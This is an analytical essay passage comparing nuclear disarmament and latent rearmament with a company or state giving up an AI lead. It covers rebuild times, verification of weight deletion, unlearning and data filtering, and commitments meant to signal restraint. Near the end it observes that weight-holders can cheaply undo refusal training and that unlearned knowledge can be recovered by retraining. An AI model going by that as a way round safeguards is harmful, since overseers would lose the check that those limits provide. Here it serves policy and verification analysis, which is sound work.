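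Schelling then imagines a major war, or a crisis that looks likely to become one. Every responsible government has to assume the others are rearming, so it rearms too. The first to finish might bomb its enemy's weapons plants, or threaten to do so unless the enemy lets in inspectors to dismantle them. Each side could call this self-defence. "Whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt," Schelling writes, concluding that this would be "a nervous world". He preferred to keep a smaller number of real weapons. The British defence expert Michael Quinlan also thought a few modest arsenals would be more stable than virtual ones.

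Mazarr replied that countries were very unlikely to plan to fire their weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is not much reassured, since a government losing a war might well abandon its doctrine. Schelling's own article gives Mazarr some support by listing about eight wars in which one country had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the nuclear power failed. But neither country was fighting for its survival or racing an enemy to the bomb, so their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen in the war Schelling feared.

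Whether a race would lead to an attack depends largely on how well each side's factories could survive one. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think deep tunnels could protect them. Ford is more doubtful because rearming requires plants, stores, transport and delivery systems, and an attacker could stop it by destroying any one of these. Inspections make an attack easier because they show everyone where the plants are. The bombing of Iran fits both views because it wrecked the enrichment plants but probably left most of the uranium in its tunnels.

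### Six months against twenty-four

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speeds being equal. Suppose one country starts to rearm and another follows as soon as it notices. The first then has a monopoly for

follower's rearmament time + time before the follower notices − first country's rearmament time

If two states each need six months to rearm and the second notices the first at once, they finish together and neither has a monopoly. If the second takes two months to notice, the first has a monopoly for two months. Schell's plan works fairly well in this case, because a two-month head start is a poor reward for destroying the treaty.

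Suppose one country needs six months to rearm and the other needs twenty-four. If the faster country starts and the slower one notices at once and follows, the faster one has a nuclear monopoly for eighteen months. If the slower country takes two months to notice, the monopoly lasts twenty. The faster country could use that time to bomb the other's factories, in which case the slower country might never finish.

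The slower country has no such opportunity. If it starts first, the faster country can wait up to eighteen months before starting and still have weapons as soon as the slower one does. To get a monopoly, the slower country would have to hide its work for longer than that.

Slowing rearmament equally in both countries would not lengthen a cheat's nuclear monopoly, and it would give other governments far longer to step in, as the timing test for disarmament requires. At least between two rivals, a difference in how fast they can rearm is more dangerous than the ability of both to rearm quickly.

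Some countries could almost certainly rearm faster than others. Russia routinely remakes its warheads and can probably produce many more of their cores than the United States can. Mazarr, who called such differences perhaps the most serious problem with his idea, also worried that dictatorships might rearm faster than democracies, where legislatures can cause delays. A treaty could in theory set a common speed, but Ford cannot see how anyone would enforce it, given how differently countries build and run their forces. He expects them to compete over who could rearm fastest.

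The country that is slower to rearm can feel the effects before any crisis. If it knows its rival could have a nuclear monopoly for eighteen months, it has a reason to avoid quarrels now. It might drop a territorial claim or vote the way its rival wants, even though its rival has no nuclear weapons and has made no threat.

### The argument from domination

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, calls this condition domination. It means being subject to someone else's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master who never gives an order. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Roman thought, in which a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed.

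Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, define a person as free to make a choice "to the extent that" nobody has the uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. Threats and penalties count as interference. The word "uncontrolled" matters because some interference is harmless. If I give a friend the key to my drinks cabinet and ask them to return it only with a day's notice, the friend restricts my choices on my own terms and does not dominate me.

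The definition covers organised groups as well as individuals, so it can apply to states. A country that has nuclear weapons and answers to nobody could dominate its neighbours without ever threatening them. It might seem that the country could end this by disarming, but there is an argument that it cannot:

1. An actor with an uncontrolled power to interfere with others dominates them, even if it never uses the power.
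2. An actor that can regain such a power still has a power over others.
3. No actor that has had such a power can entirely lose the ability to regain it.
4. Therefore no actor can end its domination by giving the power up.

This argument implies that South Africa still dominates its neighbours more than thirty years after it dismantled its last bomb, and that a company that gave up a lead in AI would be in the same position. That seems hard to believe, so at least one step in the argument probably needs changing.

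### If mere possibility counts

The first premise is the core of republican theory, and its critics say that it proves too much. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters. None is strong enough alone to interfere with him, but any two together are. All three are benevolent and have no plans to combine. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because only their goodwill protects him and he has reason to keep them happy.

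Simpson then gives a more realistic case. A Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, villagers might have lynched him for it. They all now reject the caste system, and he draws his water without worrying. But they could still band together and attack him, and only their convictions stop them. Simpson says that on Pettit's principles the man is dominated, but so is everyone else who lives among other people, even kings and generals. Nobody can be free if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree.

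Lovett and Pettit reject this conclusion. They distinguish people who already act together from people who merely could. The villagers are only a potential team, with no common will that the man at the well could be subject to. They also accept that total protection is impossible, but deny that freedom requires it. In their view, it is enough if people can look one another in the eye without a reason for fear or deference.

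The distinction between actual and potential teams gives little reason to think that a disarmed nuclear state lacks power over others. The villagers have the strength to attack but no shared plan, whereas a disarmed state has a government that can make plans and carry them out, and lacks only the weapons. A republican could therefore hold that the state has power over others even though the villagers do not.

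The other part of the reply is more useful here because it shows which possibilities count. *Being Free, Feeling Free* sets out the rival view that the probability of interference is what matters. Lovett and Pettit also consider probability, but they ask how likely the powerful would be to succeed if they wanted to interfere, no matter how unlikely they are to want to.

In an invented example, a disarmed country has a 2% chance of ever wanting to coerce its neighbour with nuclear weapons, and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. On the rival view, the neighbour's risk is the product of the two, 1.8%. Lovett and Pettit consider the 90% the important figure. A friendlier government might halve the 2%, but the neighbour would depend just as much on its goodwill. Good inspectors and a strong response from other countries might cut the 90% to 10%, and the neighbour would then have much less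 reason to defer. Other governments tolerate Japan's latent capability mainly because they think Japan is unlikely ever to want to coerce its neighbours with nuclear weapons.

### Being able to become able

Being able to regain a weapon is different from having one, though the second premise treats them as much the same. A country with missiles ready can destroy a city today, whereas one that has dismantled its missiles can at most start rebuilding them today, and others may stop it before it finishes.

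Simpson discusses a test that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested for whether one party has power over another. The first party has this power if, with everyone else's intentions unchanged, it would succeed in interfering with the second should it want to. A country with missiles usually would succeed. Whether a disarmed country would succeed depends on its neighbours. If they intend to stop it from rearming and are able to, it would fail, so it does not now have the power. If they would stand by, it would eventually succeed, and the delay while it rearms changes very little.

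Delay alone does not make anyone free. A slave whose master keeps the whip a day's ride away is still a slave, unless he can escape or find help in that time. The second premise is therefore true of only some disarmed states.

The moral argument is also connected to the strategic one. Schell's plan depended on the ability to rearm being a form of power, because otherwise it would not deter anyone. If he was right, the second premise is at least partly true of the countries in his plan, which could frighten others with weapons they did not have. Waltz's view that factories deter nothing would count against the premise, but only until one country rearmed before the others.

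The third premise is probably true as stated. In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell himself wrote that countries' latent capacity "can never be entirely erased". Perkovich and Acton point out that no government could destroy its scientists' knowledge without gross violations of their human rights, and that watching them closely would invade their privacy.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge suggests that the former nuclear powers' advantage in rearming would probably disappear with the last generation of weapons workers. Governments could speed this up by hiring no new weapons staff in the years before they disarmed. They would still be able to build a bomb eventually, but so would every other industrial country. South Africa's neighbours, for example, have little to fear from an ability that many other countries share, though a country with no nuclear industry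 could still be at a disadvantage to all the countries that have this ability.

### How much power remains

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be weaker than it sounds. Lovett and Pettit define freedom as a matter of extent, and Pettit adds that even slight domination reduces it somewhat. A disarmed country may therefore have given up most of its power over others while keeping some. How much it keeps depends on how long rearming would take, what it would cost, how soon others would notice, and what they could do about it.

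Time and visibility reduce domination only if someone can respond. Cost works differently, by making rearmament less attractive. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit accepts this kind of check as long as it comes from outside and removes the option of interfering, replaces it with a worse one or makes it unthinkable. Severe and reliable sanctions would replace the option of rearming freely with the worse option of rearming under sanctions. A promise not to rearm does none of these things by itself, however sincere, because the country that made it can change its mind. Ritchie hopes that rearming could become as unthinkable as slavery. That might qualify, but the change of attitude would have to go very deep, since the villagers' rejection of caste is not enough in Simpson's reading of the theory.

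By this standard, Schell's plan would have mixed results. Two countries that could rearm equally fast would check each other, and neither would have much reason to defer to the other. A country that could rearm only slowly would remain partly vulnerable to one that could do it fast. A country that could not rearm at all would have to rely on the great powers to restrain one another, and would have no say in whether they did. The virtual arsenals that would best deter cheating are also the quickest to rebuild, so they would leave these weaker countries the least time to find help.

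One way to give weaker countries some control would be to put the last nuclear weapons under an international body that could use them only against a state that cheated. Roger Speed, an American analyst, proposed a version of this in 1994, with the UN Security Council in charge and its vetoes eventually removed. Perkovich and Acton doubt that it could work. Each disarming state would demand an equal voice, and many others would worry either that the body would use the weapons or that it never would. The nuclear powers would hand over their arsenals only if they trusted one another so much that they hardly needed deterrence.

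## What an AI lead consists of and how quickly it could be rebuilt

How much power a disarmed country keeps over others depends largely on how fast it could rearm. The same is true of a company or government that gives up an AI lead. Having an AI lead means having AI systems, or the means of making them, that are clearly more capable than anyone else's. The lead consists of computer files, data centers, and people, some of which would be much easier to replace than others.

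### Withholding a model and giving it up

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

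A company that withholds a model from release keeps the capability. It still has the model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The company can use the model for its own work and can decide to release it at any time. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

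The nearest nuclear equivalent to withholding a model is taking warheads off their missiles and storing them, which Mayhew and colleagues rate as having only a limited effect on irreversibility. Withholding a model may even lengthen a lead, because rivals without access to it can't train their own models on its output (a technique called distillation).

A leader can also give up its lead without giving up any capability. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the phrase "burning a lead" to describe a company that is ahead slowing down to work on safety while the others catch up. The company can do this only for as long as its lead lasts, and it keeps every model it had when it slowed down.

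### How far ahead the leaders are

The easiest gap to measure is between the best commercial models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked how long ago a commercial model had first reached the same score as each open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

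*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

These figures exclude unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company had held a model for a hypothetical four months before releasing it, its real lead over an open model 93 days behind would be about seven months, unless the open developer also had an unreleased model.

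A company with a lead of a few months would lose it during a long rebuilding effort. Suppose it is four months ahead, deletes its best model and needs 22 months to make another as good. Its rivals match the deleted model after four months and are 18 months ahead by the time the company finishes, so it has recovered its old capability but not its lead. By contrast, a nuclear bomb that took 22 months to rebuild could still destroy a city, however many bombs other countries had made in the meantime.

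An AI lead is therefore easier to lose permanently than a nuclear capability, as long as other developers keep developing AI. If every developer stopped at once, the fastest to rebuild would have the lead, much as the fastest country to rearm after disarmament would have a nuclear monopoly.

Open-weight models also limit how much capability a company can give up. A company that deleted its best public model could replace it the same day by downloading one about three months behind, and no disarmed state has had a comparable option.

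### The parts of a lead

The table lists six parts of an AI lead. The replacement times for methods, data and staff are rough guesses, since nobody has measured them. Compute here means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models.

| Part | What destroying it would mean | Time to replace | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Deleting every copy | Minutes from a hidden copy; otherwise a new training run | Finished warheads |
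| Compute | Wrecking the chips, and perhaps the data centres | About six months to three years | Enrichment plants |
| Training methods | Deleting unpublished code and records | Months | Weapon designs |
| Data | Deleting prepared training material, including text written by earlier models | Months, at high cost | Enriched uranium |
| Staff | Breaking up the teams | A year or two for most jobs | Weapons scientists |
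| Inventions made with AI | Giving up unpublished results; impossible for published ones | None, if the company keeps them | Material left after a plant closes |

Model weights are easy to delete, but it is very hard to prove that no copy is left. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and notes that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save versions of it along the way.

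An AI model can be copied, but a warhead can't. Inspectors who missed a tenth of Iran's uranium would miss enough for one weapon, while inspectors who missed a single copy of a model would leave its holder with the entire model. A copy could also be hidden at a small site, since a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. But a cluster that small could do only a little work at a time, so the holder would keep the model's capability without being able to use it at scale.

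Compute is the part of an AI lead most like a nuclear programme. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and destroying one removes it for good. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips. Some chips could still stay hidden, because smuggled chips leave no formal records and governments might stockpile chips before a ban or keep inspectors out of military data centres.

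A company that destroyed its chips but kept its buildings and power supply could be giving up the part that is quickest to replace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about half a year to buy chips worth up to $1 billion, one to two years to build a data centre, and two to three years to build a very large one or a power plant, though according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Getting electricity can take longer. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) cites an average wait of four years in the United States.

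Unlike a country without centrifuges, a company without AI chips can rent them on an ordinary market because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, much of the world's AI compute is outside the top companies. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the industry will sell about six times as much computing power each quarter in two years, and replacing today's cluster will take a much smaller share of those sales.

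Many of the best training methods were never secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gained between an older kind of language model and a modern one. The changes were a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both are public, so no company can surrender them.

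A company could delete its unpublished code and notes, but its researchers would remember the main ideas. Rivals only a few months behind have probably found most of these ideas, or something that works as well. Weapon designs have kept their value for much longer than such ideas do. The practical skill of managing a huge training run is more like the tacit knowledge of bomb designers and might fade in the same way if nobody used it.

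Dispersing the staff could spread the lead more than destroy it. The weapons workers South Africa laid off had few legal buyers for their skills, whereas AI researchers could go straight to a competitor. Barnett does think inspectors would have one advantage, because so few people can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret.

Less senior staff are probably easier to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's workforce has grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, more than half the staff have been there for less than a year. If OpenAI can train that many newcomers while staying at the frontier, a company that kept an experienced core could probably rebuild its teams fairly quickly.

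Data may matter more than methods. Epoch AI's guide suggests that much of the recent progress came from better training data, and says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. Some of that money goes to practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Raw text from the internet is a little like uranium ore, and prepared data is like enriched uranium, because much of the processing is already done. Unlike uranium, prepared data can be copied at almost no cost, and a company's suppliers may have copies too.

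Some of that data could also preserve some of a deleted model's capabilities. In an early demonstration of distillation, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. A company that deleted a model but kept a large archive of its answers could train a replacement on those answers.

The last part of a lead is what the AI has already invented. Nobody can take back the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it gives Anthropic little lasting advantage now that everyone has it. An unpublished improvement in chip design or training methods would still be useful to the company after it had deleted the model that found it.

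South Africa did something similar when it closed its enrichment plant and kept the uranium. The plant's electricity records helped inspectors estimate its output, but records of an AI's running time would not show what it had discovered.

### Retraining on a tenth of the chips

Suppose a company trained its best model in three months on its full cluster. It then deletes the weights and destroys nine tenths of its chips, but keeps its staff, data and methods. The same amount of calculation now takes ten times as long:

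3 months × 10 = 30 months

Better methods reduce the amount of calculation needed. Suppose the company waits a year before it begins, and in that year the compute needed to train a model of the same quality falls threefold:

30 months ÷ 3 = 10 months

Including the year's wait, the company has its model back after 22 months, eight months sooner than if it had started immediately.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and estimates of the actual rate vary widely. The most recent, Tadepalli's from October 2026, pools four others to get about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. It is an imperfect fit because the one at the centre of those four concerns the compute needed to run a model, while the other three concern training.

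Epoch AI's guide covers only training. Its author's best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though the author warns that this guess might change from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, gives an estimate at the high end. It is based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability.

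| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Retraining after a one-year wait | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Tadepalli, low end | 20 months | 32 months |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli, central estimate | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3-fold | Assumption in the example | 10 months | 22 months |
| 7.5-fold | Tadepalli, high end | 4 months | 16 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 3 months | 15 months |
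| 60-fold | MIRI | 2 weeks | 12.5 months |

At Tadepalli's central estimate, retraining takes 12 months instead of 10, a small difference. At the low end of the range, the company would do better to start retraining immediately than to wait. With a tenfold gain, a tenth of the chips can do in three months what the whole cluster did a year earlier. With a sixtyfold gain, destroying the chips makes very little difference to anyone willing to wait a year.

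The right rate depends partly on whether other developers have also stopped. MIRI's measure reflects how quickly followers catch up, which they do partly by distilling stronger models and copying what others publish. A company that disarmed alone could rebuild its old model in the same way, so MIRI's measure may fit its case. If every developer had stopped, the company would have to find the improvements itself, with a tenth of its chips for experiments, and one of the lower rates would be more realistic.

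Some improvements also work best in large training runs. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of this, in which better methods stop helping once training compute stops growing. If this is even partly right, a worldwide freeze on compute would slow the progress assumed in the table.

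The example's bigger weakness is that the company never replaces its chips. If it kept its buildings and power supply and could buy new chips in six months, it could repeat the original three-month run and have its model back after nine months, even with no improvement in methods. Replacing the largest clusters, which cost more than the $1 billion in Epoch AI's estimate, may take longer. Even so, destroying chips has a lasting effect only if something also stops the company from buying or renting more.

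### Removing one capability from a model

A leader might prefer to keep its model and remove only a dangerous capability. It could use unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, or it could filter that knowledge out of the data before training.

Unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger gave models further training after unlearning, then asked them about removed facts that this training had not covered. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls existing techniques insufficient and estimates that better ones are one to five years away. It adds that the problem may be intractable for advanced AI, because dangerous and useful knowledge can overlap.

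Filtering the training data has worked better, at least in small models. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, reports on models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch without text related to biological threats. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated areas. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the omitted kind of text, more than ten times as much as models treated only after training could withstand.

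This is encouraging for anyone who wants to release a model safely, but 300 million tokens is tiny compared with a leading company's training data. Like the spent fuel standard for plutonium, filtering protects better against a thief than against the organisation that made the material. A developer that wanted the knowledge back could retrain on the full data, and it might still have an unfiltered model in storage.

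Neither method is much use for giving up a lead. Biological threats have their own literature, which a developer can find and leave out of the training data. But a leading model is ahead because it is better at reasoning, programming and research in general, and there is no separate body of text to remove. A company that wanted to give up that advantage would have to keep a weaker model instead.

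### How a weaker AI could help rebuild a stronger one

A weaker AI that a company keeps could help rebuild a stronger one by writing code, preparing data and choosing experiments, whereas a stored nuclear weapon does not speed up the production of the next one.

The best recent evidence on choosing experiments is *TasteVal* (2026), which compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments, which a separate coding program ran, and drew conclusions from the results, all within a budget of 40 hours on a single chip or the equivalent. The benchmark measured how much compute each model needed to match the best of the experts. The experts needed about 7% as much compute as o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

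The margin of error for each model is wide, and small experiments like these do not always predict what will work in a huge training run. But efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a model only a year behind the frontier would be a much worse research assistant than the current best, although still far better than o1.

There are also signs that AI is contributing to everyday work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added a piece of work requiring very high effort on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. Better tools are the likely reason, though the contributors may also have changed how they worked.

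If a weaker model doubled the pace of research in the retraining example, the compute needed would fall ninefold in a year instead of threefold, and retraining would take a little over three months instead of ten. The company would have its old model back after about 15 months instead of 22. Keeping a weaker model would thus shorten the rebuild, as keeping a stock of low-enriched uranium does. Unlike the uranium, which does not make the centrifuges spin faster, the model could also speed up the rest of the work.

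The help might also compound, if each improvement made the AI better at finding the next one. Tadepalli models whether this could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to take over more kinds of research task and do more work per chip, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The second was usually harder to meet. At the central estimate, each doubling of research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

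Destroying chips would slow this down because the company needs them both to train the new model and to run the AI researchers. With a tenth of its chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the weaker model. Human researchers' time would matter more again, and so would any experiments too large for the remaining cluster.

Deleting the weaker models as well would be of limited help. As long as others publish open-weight models a few months behind the frontier, a company that had erased every model it ever trained could download one capable of assisting with research and start again.

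## How an AI leader could bind itself

A leader that deleted its best AI could probably rebuild it, or download something nearly as good. Other countries might therefore care less about what the leader owns than about what it could do to them. The leader could keep its AI and try to rule out using it against anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this.

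Patell and Guest are concerned about preventive war. Some strategists think a country far enough ahead in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible. But a rival that thought it was possible might attack the United States first, even at the risk of nuclear war. A believable promise of restraint would make such an attack less likely.

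### Two reasons to doubt a promise

A penalty that would deter the United States today might do little to deter it if AI made it far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. A fine would matter less after an enormous economic boom, and foreign governments couldn't easily punish a country that no longer needed them.

Intentions also change, which is called the "type shift" problem. Elections bring in new presidents, and a president who never wanted to dominate anyone might reconsider once doing so became easy. Similarly, a later Russian president broke Russia's assurances to Ukraine after Ukraine had given up its only leverage.

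Even so, a promise does not have to convince a rival completely. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back as long as

chance that the leader will crush it × loss from being crushed < cost of attacking first

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival would lose 200 if it were crushed and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 10%. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get one, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it, the overall chance is 12.5% and the rival attacks. Lowering only the chance that the United States would use its advantage, from 50% to 30%, cuts the overall chance to 7.5%, and the rival holds back. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

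### Why an aggressive leader would pay to look harmless

Anyone can claim good intentions, so an AI leader might try to prove its own by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost and add the foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes a later action very hard or impossible rather than only costly.

| Mechanism | When the leader pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive leader |
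|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Deters it if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on safeguards | None |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a permanent inspection office | None |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Deters it if the lost refund exceeds the gain |
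| Foreclosure guarantee | No penalty needed | Weapons that cannot attack first | Stops it, if the guarantee works |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive leader has more to gain from looking harmless than a restrained one. Suppose dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that either leader would lose 20 in a war, and that the rival will attack any leader that has not incurred a sunk cost of 10.

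| What the leader does | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing, and the rival attacks | −20 | −20 |
| Pays 10 and leaves the rival alone | −10 | −10 |
| Pays 10, then dominates the rival | −10 | 90 |

A restrained leader and an aggressive one both pay, so the payment doesn't show the rival which one it faces. Raising the payment makes matters worse. Above 20, a restrained leader would rather face the war, while an aggressive one would keep paying up to 120. Installment costs have the same flaw, because the leader owes them however it behaves.

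A penalty could instead fall only on a leader that breaks its promise. A penalty of 10 would still leave the aggressive leader with 90. A penalty of 110 would leave it with −10, so it would do better to keep its promise and get nothing. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of leader it faced, but it wouldn't need to. A penalty this large should also largely solve the type shift problem, because it would deter a leader that turned aggressive later.

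The leader must also expect to suffer the penalty. If it thinks it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty has to exceed 200, and if it thinks the chance is 90%, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. If AI also makes domination ten times as valuable, all these penalties have to be ten times as large.

Damage to reputation alone is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gains from it. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, but the requirement would be hard to word. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end sooner.

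### Chips in another country

A larger penalty could come from assets held in escrow, which a third party returns only if the leader keeps its commitment. Money works badly because the leader could wait for its refund and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them.

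The arrangement could weaken without anyone cheating. Suppose a leader houses half its computing power abroad, and its total then grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as recent chip sales. If every new chip stays at home, the share abroad falls to 8% after two years. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep sending chips abroad, and it could break a promise to do so as easily as any other promise.

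A leader strong enough to crush a rival might also take back by force the chips it keeps in a host country. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike the rival and the host at once, which is harder. But the host must be willing to destroy the chips of a country that has just shown how dangerous it is.

Hosting the chips also gives the host some power of its own. It could threaten to cut off the leader's access during an unrelated dispute. Whenever the leader used the chips, its model weights would be on them, so the host might manage to copy the weights. A host that both sides trusted would be hard to find.

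### Weapons and penalties that work automatically

Instead of relying on a host, a leader could build its promise into its weapons. It could use "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest take this idea from a 1987 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individuals from launching them without authorisation, but these locks don't constrain the government that owns the weapons.

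A weapon that unlocks only after an attack would have to detect correctly whether one had taken place. Its owner could feed it false data to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each side would also argue for the criteria it secretly knew how to fool. A rule that disables the weapon in certain places is simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its location. But a missile that shuts down on entering the enemy's airspace can't retaliate there either, so its owner would lose a deterrent as well as a means of attack.

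The leader could also keep enough ordinary weapons to attack with, or build new ones in secret. It could also attack without missiles, since Patell and Guest themselves list crippling cyberattacks and influence campaigns among the things powerful AI might make possible.

Automatic degradation is a penalty that would take effect without anyone deciding to impose it. In Patell and Guest's simplest example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. They compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran agreement, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

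An automatic penalty is harder for a powerful country to talk its way out of, but a false alarm would be disastrous. An enemy that could forge evidence of an American first strike could make the United States disable its own data centres, and the enemy could then attack. An emergency override would prevent this, but the leader could also use it to escape the penalty. Building new systems without the switch would also have to trigger the penalty, and someone would first have to detect that they were being built.

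### Limits built into chips and models

An AI leader could most directly guarantee that it won't crush another country by building AI that could not, or would not, help it do so. Special hardware could stop chips from training or running models with certain dangerous abilities, though its designers think it might take several years to develop. A developer could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how it wants its AI to behave.

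Nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. Since the leader has the weights, a rival would need proof that the model it inspected was still the one in use. The rival would also have to be confident that the leader had no other powerful AI, perhaps by tracking chips across the United States.

Limiting one model does little if the model can help build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each AI to help with a successor only if the successor has the same limits. They think this would be extremely difficult. It would also be risky, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in limits designed to be permanent. A limited model could still help with ordinary science, and the leader could turn some of the resulting inventions into weapons.

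Housing chips abroad looks the most practical of these measures, because it needs no new technology and others could see whether the leader had done it. Patell and Guest themselves say the United States is very unlikely to accept measures this intrusive today.

### Lengthening breakout time

Other proposals would limit how quickly anyone could build a dangerous AI. A 2026 proposal follows the approach of the 2015 Iran agreement and would regulate "AI breakout time", the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to develop a gravely dangerous model starting from the models a treaty allowed. The target would be two or three years, in the hope that the true figure was at least one year.

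Regulators could lengthen breakout time by restricting chips or by ordering developers to delete their strongest models. If someone published a much more efficient training method, everyone would be closer to building a dangerous model, and regulators would have to tighten the limits. But no one can measure AI breakout time as confidently as Iran's, which experts could work out from its number of centrifuges and the size of its uranium stockpile. Stronger AI models also speed up research, so the last stage of developing a dangerous model may take less time than the first.

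*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses quantities that are easier to measure. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². These limits are low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow.

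The treaty also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored sites. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned amount of computation and about a week to reach the amount that needs approval. Small secret clusters would therefore be of limited use to anyone trying to cheat, at least at first.

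Better methods would change this. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years the same 16 chips could do in 80 days what would have taken them two years at the start. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable, even though its drafters dislike restricting research.

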